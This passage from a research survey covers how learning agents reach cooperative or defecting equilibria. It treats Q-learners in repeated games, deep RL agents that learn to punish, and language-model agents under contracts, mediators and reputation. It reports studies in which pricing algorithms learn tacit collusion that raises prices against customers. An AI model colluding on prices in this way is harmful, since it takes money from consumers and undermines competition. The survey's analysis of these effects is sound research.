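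Play runs in long batches during which both strategies stay fixed, so each learner can estimate how good every move is against the other's strategy. Between batches, it moves its table of values a fraction α of the way towards the new estimates, or sometimes leaves the table unchanged. At α = 1 it switches directly to the best reply. The learners always make some random moves and their estimates account for this, so an equilibrium here means one among strategies that include such moves.

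Which equilibria exist depends on δ and on how much the learners experiment. There are three regimes:

- **At low δ**, always defecting is the only equilibrium.
- **In a middle band**, grim trigger and always defecting are both equilibria.
- **At very high δ**, always defecting is again the only one.

The last regime seems odd because patience usually helps cooperation. It arises because one accidental act of cooperation can restart mutual cooperation. After a defection, a very patient learner facing grim trigger does best to keep cooperating at a loss until the other side cooperates by accident, because both will then cooperate for a long time. Grim trigger is therefore no longer the best reply to itself.

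Martucci and colleagues' formulas give a middle band from δ of about 0.29 to about 0.97 when the four payoffs are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 and learners choose at random 10% of the time. In the running example, with the same rate of random choice, the middle band starts at about 0.57 and the third regime never appears.

Selection matters only in the middle band. Suppose first that the learners switch directly to best replies and all 16 pairs of starting strategies are equally likely. Grim trigger is the best reply only to itself, and always defecting is the best reply to the other three strategies.

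1. In nine of the pairs neither learner starts with grim trigger, and both end up defecting.
2. In one pair both start with it, and both keep it.
3. In the other six, the learner with grim trigger has reason to defect, and its opponent has reason to adopt grim trigger. If one moves before the other, it settles the outcome, and each is equally likely to do so.

Grim trigger therefore wins in one pair plus half of six, which is four in 16. Its basin is 1/4.

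Smaller steps don't change the equilibria, but they can greatly change the size of grim trigger's basin. Martucci and colleagues prove that for any step size and any chance of skipping an update, the basin lies between 1/16 and 3/4. The lower bound counts only the one pair, out of 16, in which both learners already play grim trigger. The upper bound is higher than 1/4 because a slow learner changes its reply in one situation at a time. It may pass through grim trigger on its way from always cooperating to always defecting, and its opponent may reach grim trigger too. The upper bound excludes only the four pairs in which neither learner would cooperate even after mutual cooperation, because those pairs can't reach grim trigger.

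Where the basin falls between these bounds depends on the gaps between the values each learner assigns to the two moves. Suppose one learner always defects and the other plays grim trigger. After mutual cooperation, the first learner assigns a higher value to defecting, but its opponent's behaviour is shifting its values in favour of cooperating. The reverse is true for the second learner. Each learner's initial gap closes sooner if its values are shifting faster.

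In the running example, ignoring experiments, the two pulls are easy to work out. Against grim trigger, cooperating after mutual cooperation is better than defecting by (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ). Against an opponent that always defects, defecting is better by 1. If every combination of starting leads up to the same maximum is equally likely, the formula in the paper gives these chances that the pair ends at grim trigger:

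| δ | Pull towards cooperating | Pull towards defecting | Chance with full jumps | Chance with very small steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1 | 50% | 94% |

Slower updating thus helps cooperation at δ = 0.8 and harms it at δ = 0.6. The pulls towards cooperation and defection are equal at δ = 2/3, which is also where grim trigger becomes risk dominant. Both thresholds depend on whether the loss from defecting against grim trigger exceeds the loss from cooperating against a defector. For this starting pair, slow learners tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, while learners that jump favour neither.

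Martucci and colleagues checked their results with 2,000 simulations for each combination of settings. The predictions for very small steps remained a good guide for α up to about 1/2. In one favourable setting, grim trigger's overall basin grew from 0.25 to about 0.6. However, the simulations used the exact value of every move, as if the learners' batches were infinitely long.

Shorter batches give noisy estimates, and the noise can matter as much as the step size. Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn studied this noise in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2023), also for learners with one round of memory. Martucci and colleagues report that the fluctuations from finite batches roughly doubled the frequency of cooperative outcomes compared with the same learning process without noise. A calculation that leaves out the noise may therefore underestimate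 cooperation, at least in this game.

### Optimistic tables that play themselves

Starting values can also lead learners out of permanent defection. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner with optimistic enough starting values moves from always defecting to Pavlov in self-play, where a single table determines both sides' moves.

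For an example in which Pavlov is an equilibrium, raise the payoff from mutual cooperation to 2.5, keep the other payoffs at 3, 1 and 0, and take δ = 0.8. The learner does not experiment, and its table starts like this:

| Last round | Entry for cooperating | Entry for defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both defected | 6 | 8 |
| Both cooperated | 10 | 11 |

Defecting has the higher entry after the other two outcomes as well, so the learner begins by always defecting.

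1. Both sides defect and get 1. The entry for defecting after mutual defection falls from 8 towards 5, its true value. Once it drops below 6, both sides cooperate.
2. The table still favours defecting after mutual cooperation, so the two sides now alternate between cooperating and defecting together. The entry of 11 falls towards 8.33, the value of alternating. Once it drops below 10, both sides cooperate after mutual cooperation too.
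3. They now cooperate in every round, and the entry for doing so rises from 10 towards 12.5.

If the entry of 10 had started below 8.33, the two sides would have kept alternating and never finished the second step. If the entry of 6 had started below 5, they would have kept defecting. Bertrand and colleagues find the same failures in simulations that break one of their conditions at a time.

The proof also extends to learners that experiment a little, which reach a cooperative strategy with high probability if the steps are small. In 100 runs for each setting, cooperation disappeared when the learner experimented 20% of the time. A neural-network version of Q-learning, trained first against a random opponent and then against itself, also switched from always defecting to playing Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

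The result depends heavily on self-play. Both sides start to cooperate in the same round because they use the same table. A learner that switched alone would get 0 and soon go back to defecting. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs this assumption. They point to Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, in which two separate learners kept changing strategies but played Pavlov more than any other.

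### When learners with low payoffs explore more

A learner that is doing well has less reason to try something new. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, build this into the learning rule and show that it determines which equilibrium survives. Their rule is not designed to find efficient equilibria, as some other algorithms are.

Their players hold beliefs about each other's strategies and play close to the best reply. Play runs in epochs, with strategies fixed during each one. At the end of an epoch, a player may test its belief against what it has observed. If the belief fails, the player draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the player still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number below 1, V is the player's expected discounted payoff, and f is any positive function that rises with V. A higher payoff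 therefore makes the player less likely to explore.

The proof uses Young's method of counting rare events, but with mistakes that depend on payoffs:

1. If every player's belief is close to correct, everyone is playing nearly a best reply to what the others actually do. The players are at an approximate equilibrium, and without exploration or testing errors they would stay there.
2. To leave, at least one player must explore. The player with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to do so, so the chance of leaving is of the order of ξ raised to that lowest value.
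3. The exploring player can draw a belief that changes its behaviour so much that everyone's beliefs become wrong. All the beliefs then fail their tests, everyone draws new ones, and the group may land on any other equilibrium. No further rare event is necessary.
4. How hard it is to leave an equilibrium therefore depends only on the lowest payoff in it, and not on where the players go next. As ξ shrinks, they spend almost all their time at the equilibrium that is hardest to leave, which is the one with the highest minimum payoff.

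To see the size of the effect, set ξ = 0.01 and let f be the payoff per round. Suppose players test after every epoch, any exploration upsets the equilibrium, and each of three equilibria is equally likely to come next.

| Equilibrium | Lowest payoff | Chance of leaving per epoch | Average stay in epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| Ana gets 2.4 and Ben 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.004 | 250 |
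| Both defect | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |

Under these assumptions, the pair spends about 94% of its time cooperating. Ana's higher payoff in the unequal arrangement does little to stabilise it, because Ben is the one who disrupts it. If the two explored at different rates for the same payoff, selection would favour the one who explored more readily, and in Wang and Wu's model a player can benefit from being hard to satisfy.

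Longer memory can raise the highest minimum payoff among the equilibria but cannot lower it. A player who remembers two rounds can copy any one-round strategy by ignoring the older round, so every equilibrium with short memory has an exact copy with longer memory. Under most learning rules, additional equilibria give players more ways to reach a bad outcome, but a rule that selects the highest minimum payoff avoids this problem, at least in the long run.

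Learners may take a very long time to leave a bad equilibrium. Wang and Wu prove their theorem in the limit as ξ goes to 0, where the wait to leave any equilibrium becomes infinite. In the example, lowering ξ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the share of time spent cooperating from 94% to 99%, but a pair that starts out defecting keeps defecting for 500 epochs on average instead of 50. The choice of f affects the wait even more. If f is the total discounted payoff instead of the payoff per round, always defecting has a value of 5 at δ = 0.8, and with ξ = 0.01 the pair will take about five billion epochs to leave it.

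Two other things add to this delay. Each epoch has to be long enough to make errors in the tests rarer than exploration, and after an upset the players must find matching beliefs again by drawing at random. Even if they consider only eleven probabilities of cooperation in each of four situations, each player has 14,641 possible beliefs, and a pair has more than 200 million combinations. Longer memory improves the eventual outcome, but it slows the search by multiplying the number of situations. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method scales poorly and requires players to know the game and coordinate their epochs.

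### Pricing algorithms

In the best-known test of independent learners, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learners set prices for two competing firms (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). Each learner could choose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the last period, and δ was 0.95. With a unit cost of 1, the one-shot equilibrium price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.92. The learners knew nothing about the market and had no way to communicate.

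Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of step size and exploration. They measured profits on a scale from 0% at the one-shot equilibrium to 100% at full monopoly. Average profits were between 70% and 90% in most settings. In their main setting, the average fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

Algorithms may charge high prices because they have learned to enforce them or because they have failed to learn to compete. To distinguish the two, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in the next period, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The punishment usually made the first price cut unprofitable. This pattern resembles the stick and carrot of a penal code, but the algorithms learned it by trial and error.

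Bertrand and colleagues draw the same distinction in the theoretical literature. Earlier proofs of cooperation mostly concerned learners without memory, which can't respond to what a rival did and so can't retaliate. When such learners keep prices high, no threat of retaliation sustains those prices, and a rival could undercut them without being punished.

The main dispute is about how long the algorithms take to converge. In the middle of the range of settings Calvano and colleagues tried, they needed about 850,000 periods on average. That is more than 2,300 years if firms change prices once a day, or about 590 days if they change them every minute. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argue in *Artificial collusion* (2026) that times like these are implausible for a real market, according to a summary by Martucci and colleagues, who include Meylahn. Firms could train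 their algorithms in a simulation first, but they would have to simulate their rivals' algorithms too.

Evidence suggests that the concern extends to real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software spread after 2017. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the study found that profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted the software. We would expect this pattern if the programs were learning to respond to each other, but we cannot tell from margins which strategies they used.

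More recent work tries to estimate how likely collusion is, not just whether it can happen. Meylahn's *Quantifying the likelihood of learning collusive strategy equilibria* (2025) measures this for learners that jump to best replies, using the method that gives grim trigger a basin of 1/4. Martucci and colleagues add that a firm's step size could raise or lower the chance of collusion, even if its engineers chose it only to make learning more stable. A regulator who looked only at costs, demand and the number of firms would miss this effect.

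Wang and Wu make the strongest claim. They apply their learning rule to firms that choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough and observe each other accurately, and the learning parameters are suitable, then in every outcome that survives in the limit, every firm earns more than the least profitable firm would in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to the best they could achieve by all producing the same amount. Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions. But like their general theorem, this result holds in the limit and is subject to the same waiting times. It also applies to their own learning rule, not to the Q-learners in Calvano's experiment or the software in petrol stations.

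Competitive pricing is the bad equilibrium for the firms. But if customers count as players, collusion no longer leaves everyone better off, because customers lose when prices rise. Competition is then not a bad equilibrium in the sense that mutual defection is. A learning rule like Wang and Wu's raises the lowest payoff among the learners, who do not include the customers.

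## What happens when deep reinforcement learning agents can sanction one another?

Q-learners that set prices choose from a short list of moves. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of values, and the agents usually act in a small simulated world. The network receives an image of the agent's surroundings and outputs an action, and training makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. To punish an offender in such a world, an agent may have to learn to recognise the offence, walk into range, aim and fire.

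Deep reinforcement learning agents learn to enforce rules, but in most experiments the designers gave them a reason to punish and often the rule as well. When agents had to work out the rule themselves, some groups settled on one that was better than no rule but worse than another they could have adopted.

### Punishing at a loss

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested whether deep Q-learners would learn to punish at a loss to themselves. Groups of five played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, an agent could give up 10 units to take 3 from another, and it got some units back if the target had defected. When punishers got back 7 units, a net loss of 3, the agents did not learn to punish and no population settled on cooperation. When punishers got back 12, a net gain of 2, every population came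 to cooperate.

Punishing a defector also improved an agent's public reputation, and in some populations agents chose their partners by reputation, but this did not make up for the 3 units the punisher lost. This was a hard test, though, because a punisher lost as much as the defector did, whereas in most of the experiments on people the person fined lost about three times what the punisher paid.

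Agents took time to learn even profitable punishment. Those that could punish only their own partners at first punished many cooperators, and cooperation did not rise sharply until about episode 350 of 2,000. When bystanders punished instead, cooperation rose sooner, but some bystanders were still punishing cooperators at the end. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defection became rare before these agents had seen enough of it to learn whom to punish. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but had the lowest total reward, so the cooperation rate alone is a poor measure of how well a group is doing.

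In this experiment, the environment defined defection as the offence. Most work that combines punishment with deep reinforcement learning still relies on such external punishment rules, according to *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026).

### Practice on a pointless rule

If agents need offences to learn from, an otherwise useless rule could help them. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in a simulated world with berries in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. They define a silly rule as one with no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as a rule about what colour to wear to a funeral.

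Twelve agents learned side by side, eight of them in each episode of 1,000 steps. Berries came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous: 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. The delay made it hard to connect the loss with the berry that caused it. Agents could also fire a beam that cost them 20 points and took 35 from the target. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

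- **No rule.** Agents had to discover the poison for themselves.
- **A useful rule.** An agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others. Anyone who hit it with the beam collected 35 points, a profit of 15.
- **The useful rule and a silly one.** A second, harmless berry had the same effect on an agent's colour.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a rule. When there was a rule, they learned to hit marked agents before they learned to avoid the forbidden berries. The silly rule doubled the number of forbidden colours, so agents offended and were punished more often early in training. Later, agents under both rules ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents under the useful rule alone, and they spent less time poisoned. They also punished more accurately. Some populations with only the useful rule relapsed into hitting innocent agents, but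 those with both rules did not.

Practice of this kind reduces the group's reward, because each correct punishment lowers the total by 20 points and each mistaken one lowers it by 55. An agent that avoids the poison gains 3 points on every later berry, so a correct punishment makes up for the 20-point loss only if it prevents a poisoning that would have spoiled at least seven berries. Punishing an agent for eating a harmless berry prevents no poisoning, so it can help only through what the agents learn from it. Total reward was accordingly higher with the silly rule only in the middle of training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten parts, the advantage was clear in the third and fourth. By the end, agents had learned what they could from the silly rule, but punishments for breaking it still lowered the group's total.

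The silly rule also tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify because there were more colours or a longer delay. The benefit tended to grow with the number of players, although it was greatest with eight and did not rise steadily. A pointless rule is therefore most likely to help when a useful rule is hard to learn and agents have few chances to practise enforcing it. Galan and Izquierdo found something similar in Axelrod's metanorms model, where a stronger temptation to defect helped the norm survive by exposing more of the agents that failed to punish.

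The experiment does not explain how a group would acquire a silly rule. The environment marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers, so the agents did not choose which berries were forbidden.

### An agent that learns what its group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left the choice of rule to the agents. Their agent works as follows:

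1. Whenever one agent is in range of another, it can punish it by firing a beam. Every agent receives a record of all such opportunities, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired.
2. From these records, each agent trains its own classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish in a given situation.
3. An agent that fires when its classifier predicts punishment receives a small bonus. If it fires when the classifier predicts none, it loses twice that amount. Holding fire has no effect on the bonus.
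4. A second network chooses the agent's actions. It sees the current image and the classifier's prediction, and it learns to maximise the reward from the game plus the bonus.
5. After 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game, the classifier stops learning.

The design rewards agents for punishing whatever the others punish, but does not define what counts as an offence. This reward replaces the second-order punishment in a penal code. An agent that lets an offence pass misses the bonus but is not punished.

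Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agent in two games. In *Clean Up with Startup Problem*, apples grow only if agents clean up pollution, which comes in two types. Cleaning both types equally achieves nothing, so the group has to concentrate on one, and it makes no difference which. Every agent would rather eat apples while others clean.

In *Allelopathic Harvest*, the choice matters. Sixteen agents share 384 berry patches, which they can replant in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get 2 points from a red berry and 1 from any other, and the other half get 2 from a green berry and 1 from any other. Nobody has a special taste for blue. If all the patches have the same colour, berries grow three times as fast as when the colours are equally common. Suppose everyone eats the same number of berries, and ignore the time spent planting and punishing.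 The relative payoffs are then:

| Berries in the field | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal thirds | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All red | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 6 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 |

Every agent does more than twice as well in an all-blue field as in an even mixture of colors. Compared with an all-red field, all-blue is worse for half the agents and no better for the rest. Neither all-red nor all-green would make every agent better off than all-blue, so all-blue is not quite a bad equilibrium in the strict sense. But a coin toss between red and green would give every agent 4.5 on average, 50% more than blue.

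### How chance hardens into a norm

Early in training, the agents act almost at random and sometimes fire for selfish reasons, such as to keep a rival away from a berry. By luck, agents that have planted one colour may get hit a little more often than others. The classifiers learn this pattern and the bonus encourages every agent to follow it, which makes the pattern stronger and easier to learn. Agents take on the colour of the berries they last planted and may turn grey after eating, so the others can see who has planted the wrong colour and who has not been planting. Planting the favoured colour becomes the best way to avoid being hit.

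Agents with the classifier and bonus earned higher average returns in both games than agents using the same learning algorithm without them, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, the most common colour came to fill more than half the field on average. Agents fired about as often as those without the classifier and bonus, so the improvement came from a change in whom they hit. Results varied widely between runs and depended heavily on which norm the group happened to reach. Vinitsky and colleagues ran *Allelopathic Harvest* 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, each time with a different random seed.

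Some of the groups settled on blue. Vinitsky and colleagues say these outcomes are clearly visible in their plot of the runs, but they don't give a count. The study therefore shows that chance can select the less valuable norm, but not how often. Most of the change in planting happened in the first 100 million steps. After that, one group fell back into free-riding and a few shifted slightly, including some with a great deal of blue.

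Tests on the cleaning game showed which parts of the design mattered:

| Change to the agent | Effect on the group's return |
| --- | --- |
| The classifier never stops learning | Rises sharply, then falls away |
| Each agent learns only from sanctions it observes itself | Better than without the classifier, but below the full design |
| The bonus and the loss are the same size | Slightly lower |

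The first result makes the norms look less robust than their persistence suggests. Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Agents may start cooperating before others have stopped hitting them, so the classifier learns to recommend punishing cooperators. Or, once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier may stop recognising it as one. Either way, the norm in the cleaning game lasted because the designers fixed what the agents treated as an offence at a favourable moment.

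Groups may converge on one norm because their members tend to conform, and punishment may be only one way to express that tendency. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that infer norms from others' behavior and comply with them. These agents, which also had a built-in reason to conform, converged on shared norms without any sanctions.

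### Later tests of punishing agents

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, ran Vinitsky and colleagues' agent in a different environment, the Coin Game, and got a much worse result. In this game, two agents collect coins on a small grid. An agent gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. The two agents learned to pursue only the bonus, and ended up punishing every action and collecting no coins. If both agents punish everything, their classifiers correctly predict that everything will be punished, so each further punishment earns the bonus. Vinitsky and colleagues had warned that their design might select only harmful norms in some games.

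The developers of a rival method did this rerun, using five seeds. Also, in a group of two, the "group's" opinion is largely that of one other agent. The result still shows that a design that helped in two games can fail badly in a third.

Tang and colleagues' own agent first trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would lower its own reward the most. It then punishes those actions in proportion to the predicted harm, but less often if earlier punishments have not reduced them. Like people who punish only when they benefit from it, such an agent has no reason to enforce a useless ritual.

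Their method reached high returns in all four simulated worlds, and nearly all of this came from predicting harm. With an untrained predictor, the return in the Coin Game fell from 24.6 to 0.01. Punishing at a constant rate made almost no difference when the agents played each other, but it wasted effort on opponents that never changed their behavior.

However, a fixed formula determines whether these agents punish, and they learn only how to act in the game. Tang and colleagues' analysis of a public goods game shows how strong this assumption is. With five players and a multiplier of 3, a player who contributes 1 unit loses 0.4. If each of the other four fines a non-contributor f, contributing is the better choice when 4f > 0.4, or f > 0.1. The cost of imposing fines does not affect this condition, because an agent bears it whether or not it contributes. In their simulations, fines of 0.3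 or more produced full cooperation at every cost they tried.

Automatic fines also change the selection problem. One of the worlds is a stag hunt for four agents, in which a hare is worth 1 point and any agent can fine a hare hunter up to 0.4. The agents hunted stags under the new method and hares under most of the others. But an agent that takes a hare loses 1.2 points, more than the hare is worth, if all three others see it and fine it in full. The fines had made hunting hares unprofitable, so the agents did not have to move from a safe equilibrium to a better one.

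A group must also pass its norms on to newcomers. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) conjectures that newcomers adopt existing norms by observing whom the group sanctions. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newcomers in simulated cafés, shops and similar places. Scripted residents follow one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as which door to leave by, and everyone can see when someone is sanctioned. Deep Q-learners trained for a million steps on each rule, but completed their task without a violation in only 8.0% or 12.7% of tests, depending on the network type, and in 2% when the layout was new. With no penalties for violations or collisions, one of the network types completed the task every time. The best language-model agent completed the task without a violation in 55.3% of tests.

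A million steps is short compared with the hundreds of millions in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, so longer training might help. But a newcomer that needed that long to learn a local rule would do a lot of damage while learning it.

### Two ideas of a fair outcome

The groups so far trained together, which gave them a chance to converge on the same norm. Agents from different developers may meet only after training. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, showed how this can make cooperative agents fail. Their simplest example is a coordination game that two players repeat:

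| | B | S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is a strict equilibrium for both to choose B and another for both to choose S. Neither is better for both players, and each has a respectable principle behind it:

- **The highest total** favours B, with 5 against 4.
- **The highest minimum** favours S, with 2 against 1.
- **The highest product** favours tossing a public coin between the two, which gives 3 and 1.5 on average. Their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either outcome alone.

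Suppose Ana's developer trains her agent to maximise the total payoff, and Ben's trains his to maximise the minimum payoff. Ana's agent always chooses B and Ben's always chooses S, so both get 0 in every round. Either agent would gain by switching to the other's choice, so this is not an equilibrium. The mismatch continues because both agents have stopped learning.

Agents can fail in this way even if nobody has given them a principle of fairness. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a learner that anticipates its partner's updates. An ordinary learner shifts its policy in the direction that raises its own payoff, as if the other's policy were fixed. LOLA adds a term for how the shift will affect what the other learns next. If θ₁ and θ₂ are single numbers that describe the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ are the players'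 payoffs, the first player changes θ₁ by

α ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + αη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

where α and η are step sizes. The last factor measures how a change in the first player's policy alters the second player's incentive to change theirs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a learner can use this influence to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner.

Stastny and colleagues compared pairs of LOLA agents that had trained together with pairs whose members came from separate runs. Both kinds of pair cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coordination game, agents that had trained together reached an efficient outcome, but it differed from run to run, so agents from separate runs often failed to match. If half the runs ended on each outcome, two agents from different runs would fail to match half the time. The norm that agents learned depended in effect on the random seed, and their success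 in training did not show whether they could coordinate with agents from other runs.

The second algorithm is a form of tit for tat for complex games. The agent learns one policy that maximises some measure of welfare and another that minimises its opponent's reward. It starts with the first and switches to the second for a while if the other player seems to be defecting. In the coordination game, this agent does not treat a mismatch as defection, so it keeps failing to coordinate with its partner.

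Stastny and colleagues found that agents did punish each other in a variant of the Coin Game. Two players can collect a shared coin only by stepping on it together, and one of them benefits more from it. Other coins can be taken by only one player. The players' combined reward is highest if both always go for the shared coin. A more equal division lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take its own coin, but an agent that maximises the combined reward may treat this as defection and punish the other player.

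They scored the outcomes from 0, for a complete breakdown, to 1, for the best result under either principle:

| | Second agent maximises the total | Second agent also values equality | Second agent accepts either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First agent maximises the total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent also values equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

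Only one of the two mismatches led to a breakdown, presumably the one in which each agent's principle favours that agent. When the principles are swapped, each agent is content with what the other wants. The scores may also overstate the algorithms' performance, because Stastny and colleagues discarded some training runs. These included runs of the coordination game in which agents meant to maximise the total payoff had learned the equal outcome instead.

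### The price of being flexible

The agents in the last row and column are norm-adaptive, meaning they can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each starts with one principle from a list. If its partner seems to be following another principle on the list, the agent picks a principle again at random. It punishes only behaviour that no principle on the list would explain.

In the coordination game, two flexible agents that draw B or S with equal probability lose one round to mismatches on average. After that they match, and each outcome is equally likely. If only one is flexible, it ends up following the other's norm. Ignoring the lost rounds, the payoffs to Ana and Ben are:

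| | Ben's agent is flexible | Ben's agent insists on S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ana's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Ana's agent insists on B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken between the developers. Each does best to make its agent insist if the other's agent is flexible, and to make it flexible if the other's insists. Flexibility prevents the breakdown, but it moves the selection problem earlier, to when developers decide how flexible to make their agents.

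A public signal can coordinate players in a game of Chicken, as a traffic light does at a crossroads. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026), a norm specifies how a player responds to a signal and what they expect of the other player. Suppose two drivers get 3 each if both stop and 0 each if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. A signal that never shows green to both drivers could still show red to both, and the pair does best when both stop. But if it shows red to both more than a third of the time, a driver who sees red will go, because the other driver is likely enough to have stopped too. The signal also works only if players read it the same way, and agents from separate developers may not.

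Stastny and colleagues prove that if two inflexible agents come from different equilibria, neither can get more than it would in the equilibrium that is worse for it. In the example, Ana's agent can get at most 2 and Ben's at most 1. If Ana's agent could get more than 2 against Ben's, a player in the S equilibrium would gain by switching to the policy of Ana's agent, and S would not be an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to Ben's agent. The limit holds even if the agents can communicate. Flexible agents can exceed it, averaging 3 and 1.5, but only with policies that an insistent opponent can exploit.

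## What do language-model agents do under enforcement mechanisms?

A language-model agent can read a local rule as text and act on it at once, whereas a deep reinforcement learning agent may need millions of steps to learn it. Researchers can therefore compare how the same agent behaves under several enforcement mechanisms. The agent's expectations about other players come from its training data and its prompt. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language-model agents usually cooperated most when they could bind themselves in advance and less when they had to rely on retaliation, and they used fines poorly.

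### Four mechanisms that could all sustain cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which they count as six models. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own points. The agents played the running prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two other dilemmas:

- **The traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a price from 2 to 5 units. If the prices match, both receive that price. Otherwise the lower bidder gets the lower price plus 2 and the higher bidder gets it minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both name 2.
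- **A trust game.** One player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares, but the second can get 20 by keeping everything.

Without any mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, though it free-rode in about 80% of the public goods games.

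Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and each agent saw its new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, the agent also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. For mediators and contracts, every agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract.

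In the scores below, 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for full cooperation.

| Mechanism | Average score, equal mix of models | Score after better earners spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

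Tewolde and colleagues prove that a cooperative equilibrium exists under both fuller reputation records and contracts, and a continuation probability of 0.8 is high enough for it. Yet agents scored 0.23 with fuller reputation records and 0.80 with contracts. The existence of the equilibrium can't explain this gap, so it must come from whether the agents reached it.

Contracts and mediators reduce the need to guess what other players will do. The vote gives all the players the same plan, and only one proposal has to be good. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other player did, and in the public goods game 94% would have. An agent that has signed such a contract doesn't need to predict what the others will do. Mediators scored lower than contracts on average because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed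 to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

Some models gained more than others. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged a payoff of 1.14, more than it would get under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues report that Claude was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

Under repetition, agents had to infer each other's plans from how they played. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Agents cooperated much less when their partners changed. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the last round, so a bad record did bring worse treatment. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, which weakened the reward for a good record. Agents mentioned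 uncertainty about the others' intentions in their written reasoning for 58% of their decisions under reputation.

When Tewolde and colleagues varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models' cooperation hardly changed, unlike people's. However, grim trigger is risk dominant at every value they tested, and they did not test δ between 1/2 and 2/3, where cooperation is riskier.

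### When users switch to models that earn more

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually moving to the more successful models. They used replicator dynamics, in which models that earn more than the average gain users, and started with users split equally among the six models. The models did not learn during the 1,000 steps.

Without a mechanism, this pressure removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average score falls from 0.07 to 0.02. When the game is repeated, the same pressure raises the average score from 0.59 to 0.99, because models that cooperate with one another eventually earn more than models that defect.

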